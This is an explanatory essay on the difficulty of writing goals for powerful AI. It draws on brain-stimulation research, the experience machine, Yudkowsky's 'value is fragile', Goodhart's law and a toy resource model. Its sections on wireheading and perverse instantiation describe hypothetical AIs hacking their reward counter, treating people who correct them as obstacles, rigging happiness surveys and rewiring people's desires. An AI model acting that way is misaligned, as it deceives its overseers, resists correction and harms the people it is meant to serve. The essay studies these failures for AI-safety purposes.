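The rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed most of the time while the current was on and largely stopped when it was off. The current made no difference for rats with electrodes in the caudate, and the two rats in the bottom row seem to have avoided the current. Most sites were tested in only one or two animals, so the table gives a rough picture, but the septal result is clear. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the original conclusion that control over the septal animals was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by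 any other reward" in previous animal experiments.

In later experiments, described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) found that rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate one site. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and put up with far more pain in their feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or the whole day, so it apparently had enough at some point. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such limit.

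All this pressing shows that the rats wanted the current, but not necessarily that they enjoyed it. Neuroscientists now distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. It was natural to infer liking from wanting, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still describes the 1954 experiment as having "brought pleasure into the brain". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) attributes wanting to a large and robust system that uses the chemical messenger dopamine. Liking depends on a much smaller and more fragile circuit, which may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

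Only a few small patches of tissue in that circuit, called *hedonic hotspots*, can amplify liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) explains how researchers find them. Human infants, other primates and rats make similar "liking" faces at sweet tastes, and quite different faces at bitter ones. Researchers stimulate a tiny region of a rat's brain, often by injecting a drug, and see whether the rat makes more "liking" faces when it tastes sugar. They have found hotspots in parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. The causal evidence comes from rodents, though *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports similar pleasure networks in humans.

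Because of this distinction, "pleasure in the brain" describes at least two different goals. If the AI measures dopamine activity, or how hard people will work for more stimulation, it could fill the world with people who crave the next pulse and hardly enjoy it. If it measures activity in the hotspots, it will probably produce real pleasure, or at least whatever the hotspots produce. Muehlhauser and Helm describe this as a "pleasure gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation. An AI could apply the strongest possible gloss to everything a person feels, or to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground.

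The scientific test for liking is a facial expression, so measuring the brain is closer to Hibbard's proposal than it seems. A rat's expressions are good evidence in the laboratory because the rat isn't trying to influence the researchers, and the researchers gain nothing by manipulating its face. An optimiser that scored points for those expressions would gain by producing them directly, which would make them unreliable as evidence of liking.

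### A machine that seizes its own reward

AI researchers also use "wireheading" to describe an AI producing its own reward signal directly. For example, an AI might be rewarded for the number of smiles counted by a network of cameras. It could operate on people so that they can't stop smiling, or hold photographs of smiling people up to the cameras. It could also break into the computer that keeps the count and enter the largest number the computer can store. Only the last plan is wireheading in this sense, because the other two still rely on the cameras. It doesn't require doing anything to people's faces, but anyone who tried to correct the number would be an obstacle.

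Not every AI would do this. Tomasik (2014) argues that it depends on how the AI evaluates a change to itself. Suppose it considers replacing its current objective with one that always returns the highest possible score. If the AI cares about the score it will read afterwards, the replacement is the best action available. If it judges the resulting world by its current objective, the replacement looks terrible, because an AI with a permanently perfect score would stop working on what that objective measures. Tomasik presents the argument as speculative and mentions having heard of real AIs that did wirehead themselves. A simpler system could also get stuck by accident, like a light-seeking robot pressed forever against a bulb.

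Muehlhauser and Helm are concerned with an AI whose objective refers to the state of the world. They set aside machines that seize their own reward, because they suspect that an agent that only maximises its reward might never become superintelligent, since it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Preventing an AI from tampering with its own reward doesn't protect the people around it. If its objective measures human pleasure, the AI can leave that objective intact and satisfy it as written by wireheading everyone.

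### Satisfied desires and the absence of suffering

Someone who finds the stimulated brains repellent might instead give the AI the goal of fulfilling people's desires, since few people want electrodes in their brains. The AI would have to list those desires, using what people say and do or data from their brains, and check how many are fulfilled. If the goal only requires people to believe their desires have been fulfilled, the AI could achieve it with a convincing lie.

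Even on the stricter reading, the AI can raise the score by removing desires instead of satisfying them. Someone with a hundred desires, sixty of them satisfied, scores 60%, and would score 100% if the AI removed the other forty. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a very powerful AI to find it easier to rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfies them completely than to run a utopia for people as they are. No world can fully satisfy someone whose preferences contradict each other, such as a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Desires also conflict between people. If two people want to win the same election, one will be disappointed unless the AI makes one of them stop wanting it. Russell's machine, described earlier, uses a gentler version of this method when it persuades people to have fewer children.

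An obvious fix is to count only the desires people have now. This removes the AI's incentive to change those desires, but it also ignores any that people develop later. If somebody took up the violin next year, their new desire to play wouldn't count, so the AI would have no reason to help.

An AI told to minimize suffering would score best by killing everyone painlessly, just as an AI told to minimize cancer cases would score best by killing everyone. This is true even though reducing suffering sounds like the most modest version of the goal, and relieving pain is one of the least controversial things an AI could do. It is also true whether the AI measures suffering from activity in the brain's pain systems or from people's reports. Adding pleasure to the objective gives the AI a reason to keep somebody alive, but not necessarily the people who are alive now. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest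 that an AI that counted any reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain or a computer, might replace people with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its signal as high as it could.

### Asking people

The remaining option is to let people judge for themselves. Surveys of life satisfaction typically ask people to rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. This allows for differences between people, because a monk and a racing driver can both answer 9. It also avoids some of the worst plans so far, because dead people can't give a score and a person in constant pain is unlikely to give a high one.

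The highest possible result is a 10 from everyone who answers. An AI could get closer to it by curing diseases and reducing loneliness, but it could do so faster by asking on sunny Fridays, rewording the question, dropping miserable people from the sample, or rewarding high answers and punishing low ones. The AI Safety Book section notes that people can become less satisfied with their own income when others around them earn more. An AI could therefore raise some people's scores by cutting or hiding their neighbours' pay. With enough power, it could alter people's brains so that they said "10" but felt exactly as before.

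Self-reports are unreliable even when nobody is manipulating them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), who showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed. The rest explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, and one said he liked her smile, though the woman he had originally picked looked solemn. If people can be this wrong about a choice they made seconds ago, a rating of their whole life is unlikely to be exact, though it may still be better evidence of happiness than a smile.

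A developer can use ratings like these without telling an AI to maximise them. The AI Safety Book section describes an "artificial conscience" for an AI that has some other task. The AI estimates the reward it expects from each action, Q, and a separate model estimates the action's effect on human wellbeing, U. If U falls below a threshold τ, the system subtracts a penalty γ from Q. The wellbeing measure only has to detect bad outcomes, which is much easier than ranking the best ones, and the AI gains nothing by pushing U far above the threshold. It can still benefit from finding harmful actions that the wellbeing model overrates. People's ratings are much closer to the centre of the objective when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval.

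### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm use a story to explore whether a better theory of what is good might avoid these results. An unstoppably powerful genie says it will return in fifty years. By then, you must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master orders, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

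The genie has two important properties. *Superpower* means it can reshape reality to achieve its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. *Literalness* means it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm give it one theory after another. It makes the tiny minds when told to maximise pleasure, kills everyone painlessly when told to minimise suffering, and rewires people to want very little when told to satisfy desires.

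Giving the genie moral rules works no better, because rules can conflict, and even a single rule against harming people gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the genie instead learns right and wrong from examples, it faces the problem of the tanks and the smiley faces. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory fails. They list more than a dozen they haven't tried, including Kantian ethics and several theories of virtue, and invite readers to test them.

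The argument changes if the genie loses one of its properties. Without superpower, it is mostly a nuisance, like Wiener's slow machine. A household robot told to maximise its owner's pleasure might serve cake at every meal until the owner changed the instruction. With superpower, the same mistake would fill the universe with cake, or with something easier to produce that has the same effect on the brain.

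For at least some moral theories, removing the genie's literalness makes less difference than one might expect. A hedonistic utilitarian holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that there should be as much of it as possible. A genie that understood this perfectly and did what the theorist meant would still look for the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The tiny minds follow from the theory itself, and some hedonists would accept them. The same is true of painless extinction, which Muehlhauser and Helm trace back to a 1958 philosophy paper that criticized a moral theory and was not about machines.

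The other failures depend much more on the genie taking its instructions literally. Somebody who wants people's desires satisfied means the desires they already have, and a genie with common sense would know that rewiring those desires would be cheating. A rule against harm also works far better if the genie interprets "harm" as a decent person would, and chooses the lesser harm when it can't avoid both. Better judgement only partly helps a genie that learns from examples, because a very powerful genie will create situations unlike any in its examples, and in some of these situations even people wouldn't yet know what to say.

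The story also assumes that nobody gets a second attempt, though Muehlhauser and Helm don't list this among the genie's properties. Russell had the same worry about systems with worldwide effects. The argument is much weaker without this assumption. If the genie tried each theory on one village for a month and then asked how things had gone, most of the bad theories would fail without doing unbearable harm.

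A person who types "make people happy" usually means something much richer than hedonistic utilitarianism and relies on the listener to know it, so a literal reading distorts their request more than it distorts that theory. A genie with common sense would serve them much better, as long as its objective included acting on what they meant. Without that objective, it could work out their meaning and still not act on it.

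## Choosing what else the goal must contain: growth, learning, love and diversity

People who ask an AI to make them happy usually want more than a pleasant feeling. They also want to grow, learn, love and be loved, and have variety in their lives. Whoever writes the goal has to decide whether to list these things. Listing them may be unnecessary. If people want to learn only because learning makes them happy, a goal of happiness already covers learning, and the AI will provide as much of it as is useful for making them happy. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a thought experiment that separates happiness from most of the things that normally come with it.

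### The experience machine

Nozick asked readers whether they should plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experience they wanted. The machine would stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, Nozick removed some reasons to refuse. Users forget that they chose the machine, so knowing about it can't spoil their pleasure. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

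Nozick expected most people to refuse. Many philosophers thought this nearly disproved hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality, though not always for reasons to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% found it depressing that the 1974 version takes people out of the tank every two years.

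De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, argues that the refusal may come from risk aversion and status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard's earlier experiments turned the story round. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologises and asks whether you would like to leave. The share of people who choose the machine depends heavily on how the experimenter puts the question:

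| What people had to decide | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Leave real life for the machine, as in Nozick's story | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up to a life quite unlike the one they know | 59% |
| Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in each and enjoyed the machine far more | 55% |
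| Advise the same stranger when both lives are equally enjoyable | 10% |

If people refused Nozick's machine because they cared so much about reality, most should also have wanted to leave it when told they were already inside. Yet half of those offered a real life in Monaco chose to stay. The reversed story is also biased, however, because the machine is now the life people are used to. Weijers reports two further objections from Smith. De Brigard's groups were too small, with only 24 people answering the prison version, and the reversed story treats relationships differently from Nozick's. Anyone who leaves the machine may lose everyone they know, so some people may have stayed to keep their friends rather than out of bias.

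To get round this, Weijers asked about a stranger called Boris, who has switched between the machine and reality all his life without noticing and will forget making the choice. About 55% recommended the machine. In an earlier round of the experiment, 48% recommended it when Boris was simply offered a place, and 60% when he had already spent half his life there. So attachment to the status quo shifted the result by about 12 percentage points, a noticeable effect that doesn't explain everything.

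Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's life in the machine was also much more fun than his life outside it. People might value reality and still think so much extra pleasure was worth more. When Cosker-Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

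Even a very slight preference for reality would decide a choice between two equally pleasant lives, so the 90% doesn't tell us how strong the preference is. The prison and Monaco answers suggest it has limits, since many people would give up reality to escape a miserable life. Contact with reality therefore belongs in the goal, but not as an absolute rule. An AI with pleasure as its only goal would put everyone in the machine, including the 84% who would refuse, but banning the machine would fail the 16% who wanted it.

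### Deleting one value at a time

The experience machine takes away contact with reality and leaves the pleasure. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) applies a similar test to other values. He deletes one from an otherwise complete set of human values and imagines the future that a very powerful optimiser would build from the rest.

If the missing value is boredom, the optimiser finds the single best experience and replays it forever. If it is contact with reality, a mind feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has not. If none of the values refers to conscious experience, the discoveries are real but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is somewhat confused about consciousness and does not know whether this last future is possible.

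Yudkowsky concludes that value is fragile, meaning that losing any one of several values would make the future worthless, though not every value is like this. Even a very intelligent machine would not restore a missing value, because it would need that value to notice that anything was wrong. A mind without boredom, for example, could go through the same experience for the billionth time and have no standard for judging the repetition bad.

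Some people would rather let the future develop freely than tie it to human preferences. Yudkowsky also hopes for a future full of beings nothing like us, with pleasures we couldn't understand, but points out that this hope is itself a human value. A machine that maximises paperclips lacks that value and won't create such beings.

### Would a happy world contain the rest anyway?

An AI told to make people happy would give them freedom only if freedom produced more happiness than anything else it could do with the same resources. Arbital's *Complexity of value* suggests this test for the argument that the simpler goal is enough because freedom, friends and interesting work make people happy. An AI that can only nudge a society might well increase happiness by making people a little freer, but a much more powerful AI would get the highest score from a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

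**Growth** means becoming more capable, or a better person, usually by dealing with something difficult. A perfectly happy world could lack it, so that people at forty could do nothing they couldn't do at ten. Maximising happiness wouldn't lead an AI to include growth, because practice is slow and often frustrating, and the AI could immediately give people the satisfaction that normally comes after it.

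Adding growth to the objective creates new problems. Suppose the AI rates a pianist's skill from 0 to 100 and scores every improvement. If the pianist goes from 70 to 75 in a year, the AI earns 5 points. If it first damages the pianist's memory, so that the skill drops to 10, and then teaches the pianist back up to 75, it earns 65 points and can repeat this next year. Subtracting losses from gains fixes this problem. But people mostly admire growth that comes from overcoming difficulties, and an AI that scores points for difficulties overcome has a reason to cause illnesses, bankruptcies and injuries. It is also hard to say how much the AI should help, since a pupil learns nothing from a tutor who does all the exercises.

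**Learning** requires that what people come to believe is true, so it is harder to fake than the feeling of learning. A happy world without learning could still be full of people who felt brilliant. The AI would have to know a great deal to run such a world, but it would have no reason to share that knowledge, and some truths make people miserable. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines aliens who do nothing but replay the most thrilling video game level they have found, while unconscious AIs search for a better game. Their civilisation would keep learning through the AIs without the aliens themselves learning anything.

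An AI told to teach people as much as possible could set them endless drills. If it counts facts, it could teach them digits of pi forever. If it counts discoveries, it could hide existing knowledge or erase people's memories so that they discover the same things again. Most people would rather understand things that matter to them than collect facts, but an AI can't tell what matters to them without knowing much of what else they value.

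**Love** makes many people happy, but it also brings grief, jealousy and worry, and it depends on another person who may leave. An AI that maximised happiness could, like Nozick's machine, give everyone the feeling of being loved without the other person, leaving them alone but perhaps not lonely.

If the goal asks for love explicitly, the AI can create affection by rewiring people. It could make everyone adore whoever is nearest, or adore the AI itself, which is always available. A stricter definition of love doesn't solve this. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* describes psychological research indicating that people think love has to include caring about someone's well-being for that person's own sake. A rewired person could meet that definition. The problem seems to be how the caring came about. But nobody has full control over whom they love, and a friend who introduces two people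 at a party also influences their affections. Whoever writes the goal would have to say which kinds of influence are acceptable.

**Diversity** can refer to the experiences within one life or to the different ways people live. Boredom protects some kinds of variety within a life. Yudkowsky points out that people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, however often they do them, and suggests that novelty belongs at the levels between these two. Changing the colours of the pixels in a video game doesn't make it a new game. An AI that counted different experiences might only make changes like this, or show people screens of random static, no two alike.

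Yudkowsky proposes that an experience is new if it contains something to learn that earlier insights didn't cover. This rules out the static, which contains nothing to learn. It also makes diversity depend on learning, so an AI with a bad measure of learning will also have a bad measure of novelty.

People differ in how much novelty they want. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they do want something new, such as a car, they want it for the status. Another reader contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need the new *Final Fantasy*. An AI that gave everybody as much novelty as Yudkowsky likes would annoy many people who prefer repetition.

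An AI could also give everybody the same varied life. This can happen with any objective that scores each life separately and adds up the scores. Suppose there is room for ten people. The best kind of life scores 10, and nine other kinds score 9 each. One life of each kind gives a total of 91, but ten copies of the best kind give 100. The scores leave out variety between people because it isn't a feature of any single life. To protect it, the objective needs a term that depends on the whole population, and in this example that term has to favor the varied population by more than 9 points.

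Including diversity in the goal can produce variety that nobody wants. The AI could invent ten thousand religions that differ only in how their followers dress, stop people from leaving the culture they were born into, or keep a few villages poor and cruel because no others are like them. People who value a diverse society usually want the diversity to come from individuals choosing how to live. The goal therefore probably has to include freedom too, even if people use it to become more alike.

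### A longer list

Arbital quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to want for their own sake. Shortened a little and rearranged, it includes:

- life, activity and consciousness, along with strength and health
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
- knowledge, truth, wisdom and understanding
- beauty and the experience of it
- good character
- friendship, love and cooperation
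- fairness in how good and bad things are shared out
- balance in one's own life
- power, and experiences of achievement
- freedom and self-expression
- security and peace, but also novelty and adventure
- a good reputation and the esteem of others

A list like this helps catch omissions, but it isn't a finished goal. It mentions novelty but not a variety of ways of life. An experience machine could supply the "experiences of achievement" as the list words them. The list may also leave out Rob Pike's wish not to get emails from strangers' software, though peace might cover it. It doesn't weight its items, so it can't settle a conflict between security and adventure.

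Even a single item can take a long time to explain. In an example from Arbital, someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a perfect simulation. When told that relationships have to be real, it asks what a good relationship is. At each step, the person has to add something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier answers.

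Arbital uses examples like this to support the complexity of value, the thesis that no short description covers what people care about. It distinguishes three claims. Value is intrinsically complex if it consists of many independent facts. It is incompressible if no simple principle generates those facts. It is fragile if a small gap in the description destroys most of the value, so that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve 0% of what was possible instead of 95%. Value could be complex without being fragile, just as a stew with thirty ingredients can taste fine without any one of them.

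The case for incompressibility starts from the fact that most long strings of data can't be shortened. Fewer than one in a trillion trillion random 1,000-byte files could be reduced to 990 bytes. But human values come from evolution and culture and are not random, and most of the files people keep, such as books and photographs, can be compressed a good deal. Past attempts to compress values are better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to the compression of sensory information. According to Arbital, both attempts failed, and most people who refused the experience machine would presumably agree about Bentham.

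### Hedonists, and people who expect a simple answer

Some people like the kind of future Yudkowsky considers worthless. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, mentions friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with experience machines. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason to reject pure bliss, at least once other duties, such as preventing suffering elsewhere, were complete.

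Hedonists can also try to explain why most people refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Silverstein (2000) that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in reality, so people who refuse are still pursuing pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, this argument relies on unconscious desires that nobody has demonstrated, but a weaker version is plausible. The thought of plugging in is distressing, and people avoid distress even when accepting it would benefit them later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

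Adding more values to the goal isn't a safe choice if hedonists are right. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. Anybody who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would think this future had lost almost everything. To a hedonist, a future of striving, art and friendship could be just as wasteful, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

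Still, a mixed goal treats hedonists and everyone else more evenly than a goal of pure bliss does. If the goal includes freedom, hedonists can plug themselves in and leave everyone else alone, whereas under a goal of pure bliss nobody else can opt out. This won't satisfy a hedonist who wants the whole universe used as efficiently as possible, but other people have little reason to agree to that.

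Others suspect that human values will turn out to be simple once people have thought about them long enough. People would be glad to lose much of the complexity in their minds, such as a craving for cigarettes. Arbital concedes that nobody can rule out a simple answer without first settling what makes anything valuable. A reader of its page argued that this makes little practical difference, because hardly anyone is confident enough in a simple answer to commit to it irrevocably. That seems right. Somebody who thinks only happiness matters, but isn't sure, shouldn't give an AI a goal that makes it impossible to change course later.

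### Would any intelligent mind get bored?

Perhaps the AI would provide variety without anyone asking. Every agent has to divide its effort between exploring options that might be better and exploiting the best one it has found so far. An agent that never explored would miss better options and lose out to its competitors. So any successful mind might develop something like boredom, as humans did.

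Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration requires much less novelty than people want. Suppose somebody will eat 10,000 dinners in a city with 200 restaurants, cares only about food quality, and never tires of a dish. A sensible plan is to try every restaurant twice and then eat the remaining 9,600 dinners at the best one. A paperclip maximiser would do much the same. It would research heavily at first, do less as the discoveries became less valuable, and then keep using the best method it knew. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but novelty has since become a terminal value, something people seek for its own sake.

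The answer is weaker if the restaurants keep changing their menus, because then exploring stays useful. But even in a changing world, the AI could do the exploring itself, as in the alien civilisation, while people's lives stayed exactly the same.

### Small errors and missing pieces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the deletion test says much about the mistakes real systems will make. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. But systems that learn from large amounts of data tend to make other kinds of mistakes. Grace shows eight unselected computer-generated faces, all of which have noses.

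Grace adds that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after thinking things over, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. An AI whose values fell within this region might be no worse, on average, than other humans controlling the future. So people need to align an AI closely enough rather than perfectly, though nobody knows how close is enough.

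This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI that learns from people to miss a whole value. It is less helpful to someone writing a goal by hand, who is still in the position of the child. The comparison also leaves out optimisation. A program that generates typical faces doesn't search for the most face-like image possible. If it searched every possible image for the one a face recogniser scored highest, the result might not look like a face, much as the search for smiles could end in molecular smileys. An AI can know human values well enough to imitate a decent person and still go wrong when it maximises its own measure of them.

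Carlsmith argues that if extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values ruins the future, then people are a danger to each other too. Classical utilitarians want the best balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. The two groups have a great deal in common today, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Even two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each think the other had wasted the universe.

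Someone who trusts humans but not AIs has to believe that human values are similar enough to one another, or would become so on reflection. Carlsmith considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. But Carlsmith also thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If that is true despite their differences, small differences in values can't always ruin the future, and some AIs with roughly human values might do well enough too.

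MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a milder kind of fragility. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people with great freedom, many cultures to choose from and no war. They argue that a single flaw, such as the wrong treatment of digital minds or too little diversity, could make even this world fall far short of what was possible, losing most of the potential value. In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If happiness and freedom both score 0.9 but diversity scores 0.1, the average is 0.63 but the product is only 0.08. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03.

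The low score for diversity would reduce the total much less if this model averaged the factors instead of multiplying them. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the product only as one way to think about the problem, and their conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's, since they accept that a future far below the best could be wonderful. By their definition, a future is worth less than half of a near-best one if a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction would be better. Many people would refuse to give up common-sense utopia for that coin toss, which suggests that they value it at more than half. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but after comparing several families of moral theory they find only a few on which a near-best future would be easy to reach.

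Someone giving an AI a goal doesn't necessarily need the best possible future. If they can't get everything right, they should worry most about omissions that would leave no one to benefit, such as leaving out consciousness. Too little variety would make common-sense utopia poorer, but its inhabitants would still have lives worth living.

### Asking the AI to love humanity

A list of values will probably be incomplete and has no weights, so a single concept that already contained everything on the list would be very useful. Prinzing proposes love as that concept. Developers would start with an AI of roughly human ability and give it the final goal of loving humanity. As it became more capable, it would better understand what love is and how someone who loves people behaves. Hibbard also wanted machines to love all humans, but Hibbard's machines were to learn from faces and voices, while Prinzing's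 AI would study psychology and real loving relationships.

Prinzing thinks the AI should have the kind of love found between close friends and family members, rather than romantic love, along with compassion for people in need. In studies across several cultures, people associated love above all with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. Someone who loves you doesn't always give you what you ask for. If you want a house by the sea, a loving friend who thinks it would be bad for you may not help you get it. A loving father sometimes lets his daughter struggle so that she can grow.

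Prinzing argues that an AI that loved a terrorist would not help to destroy the terrorist's enemies, because it would love everyone equally, including those enemies. If two friends each demanded that it take their side, it would probably withdraw from both and hope that they made up. Where people merely want different things, it could give them separate places to live, such as a free-market society for a hedge fund manager and a farming community for a hermit.

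Deciding whom the AI should love is harder. Prinzing leans towards all persons, but people disagree about whether foetuses and animals are persons, and an AI that loved both might forbid abortion and eating meat. Prinzing tentatively suggests letting the AI find out what a person is.

Love also comes with limits that a goal such as "promote well-being" lacks. Somebody who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs couldn't plausibly claim to have loved him. The AI would also have examples of love to learn from. Another proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Prinzing thinks love has an advantage over this because nobody has ever observed such an idealised wish.

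The goal "love humanity" covers the four values much better than "make people happy" does. An AI that loved people as a good parent loves a child would let them grow, tell them the truth, and presumably want them to have friends other than itself. It is less clear that it would care about preserving many different ways of life, since this variety may not benefit any one person in particular, but respecting people's choices would preserve much of it.

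The proposal has a large gap, though, because it assumes that somebody has already worked out how to get concepts such as love into a machine, which is where the plans based on smiles went wrong. Even with those concepts, the AI can't promote people's well-being without knowing what is good for them. Prinzing mentions a religious zealot who forcibly converts people in the sincere belief that this helps them. Prinzing answers that a superintelligence would have better-informed views about well-being than we do, and that people mostly agree about which things are good for a person, even if they disagree about why.

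That agreement may not hold once technology is very advanced. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the main theories of well-being lead to similar advice today. Money, health and education usually help people whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Once somebody can design new kinds of minds, the theories imply very different futures. An AI that loved humanity and had concluded that only pleasure mattered might, out of love, put everyone in the experience machine. So the single word can replace the list in the instruction, but the AI still needs most of the list to follow it.

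An AI could also perversely instantiate the goal of love. In the research Prinzing cites, people feel compassionate love when they see somebody in distress or need, so an AI that ranked futures by how much compassion it would show in them would have a reason to keep people in need. Prinzing would object that loving doesn't mean maximising anything, and people do seem to love each other without trying to maximise the total amount of love. But Prinzing admits that we can't spell out the procedure they follow instead, and we would have to do that before we could write it into an AI's objective.

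## Calculating the loss when a value is missing or wrongly weighted

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that losing one value could make the future worthless, but he gives no way to calculate the loss. Several researchers have since described simplified worlds in which anyone can calculate it. The numbers in these worlds are invented, so they can't predict the loss from a real omission, but they show which assumptions make the loss large and which keep it small.

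The idea behind these models predates AI safety. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. Most people now know *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Suppose a government chooses policies by their effect on people's happiness ratings. If it picks the policy with the highest rating, it partly picks the one that got lucky in the survey, as happens with any inexact measure. If it pushes ratings far beyond anything seen before, the link between ratings and happiness may no longer hold. If it changes the ratings directly, as a teacher might change pupils' grades, they no longer indicate how happy people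 are. And if other people gain from high ratings, they will find ways to produce them, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

An objective that leaves out a value can do harm even if it measures everything it includes perfectly, because the things it includes compete with the missing value.

### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring one thing a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The person's true utility depends on every attribute, but the AI's objective, called the proxy, depends on only some. The AI keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

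Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system about only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The example carries over to happiness (H), learning (L), love (V) and diversity (D). Let the true value of a world be their total, H + L + V + D. None of them can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

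H² + L² + V² + D² ≤ 100.

Because each attribute is squared, raising it by 1 uses more of the hundred the higher it already is. Raising happiness from 0 to 1 uses one unit, while raising it from 9 to 10 uses nineteen. The best possible world has 5 of each attribute and a total of 20.

Suppose the world starts with 3 of happiness and 5 of each of the other three, a total of 18, and somebody tells an AI to maximise happiness alone. There are 16 unused units of resources, so the AI can first raise happiness to 5 without reducing the others. After that it has to take resources from the other three. The table shows what happens if it takes equally from each.

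| Happiness | Learning, love and diversity (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the AI improves the world, and it even passes through the best possible one as it raises happiness. The total doesn't fall back to 18 until happiness has passed 8.2. Most of the damage comes at the end, when adding the last tenth of a point of happiness takes more than two points in total from the other values. When happiness is at 9, the resources that would add 0.1 to it could instead add about 0.34 to learning, but the objective gives learning no weight.

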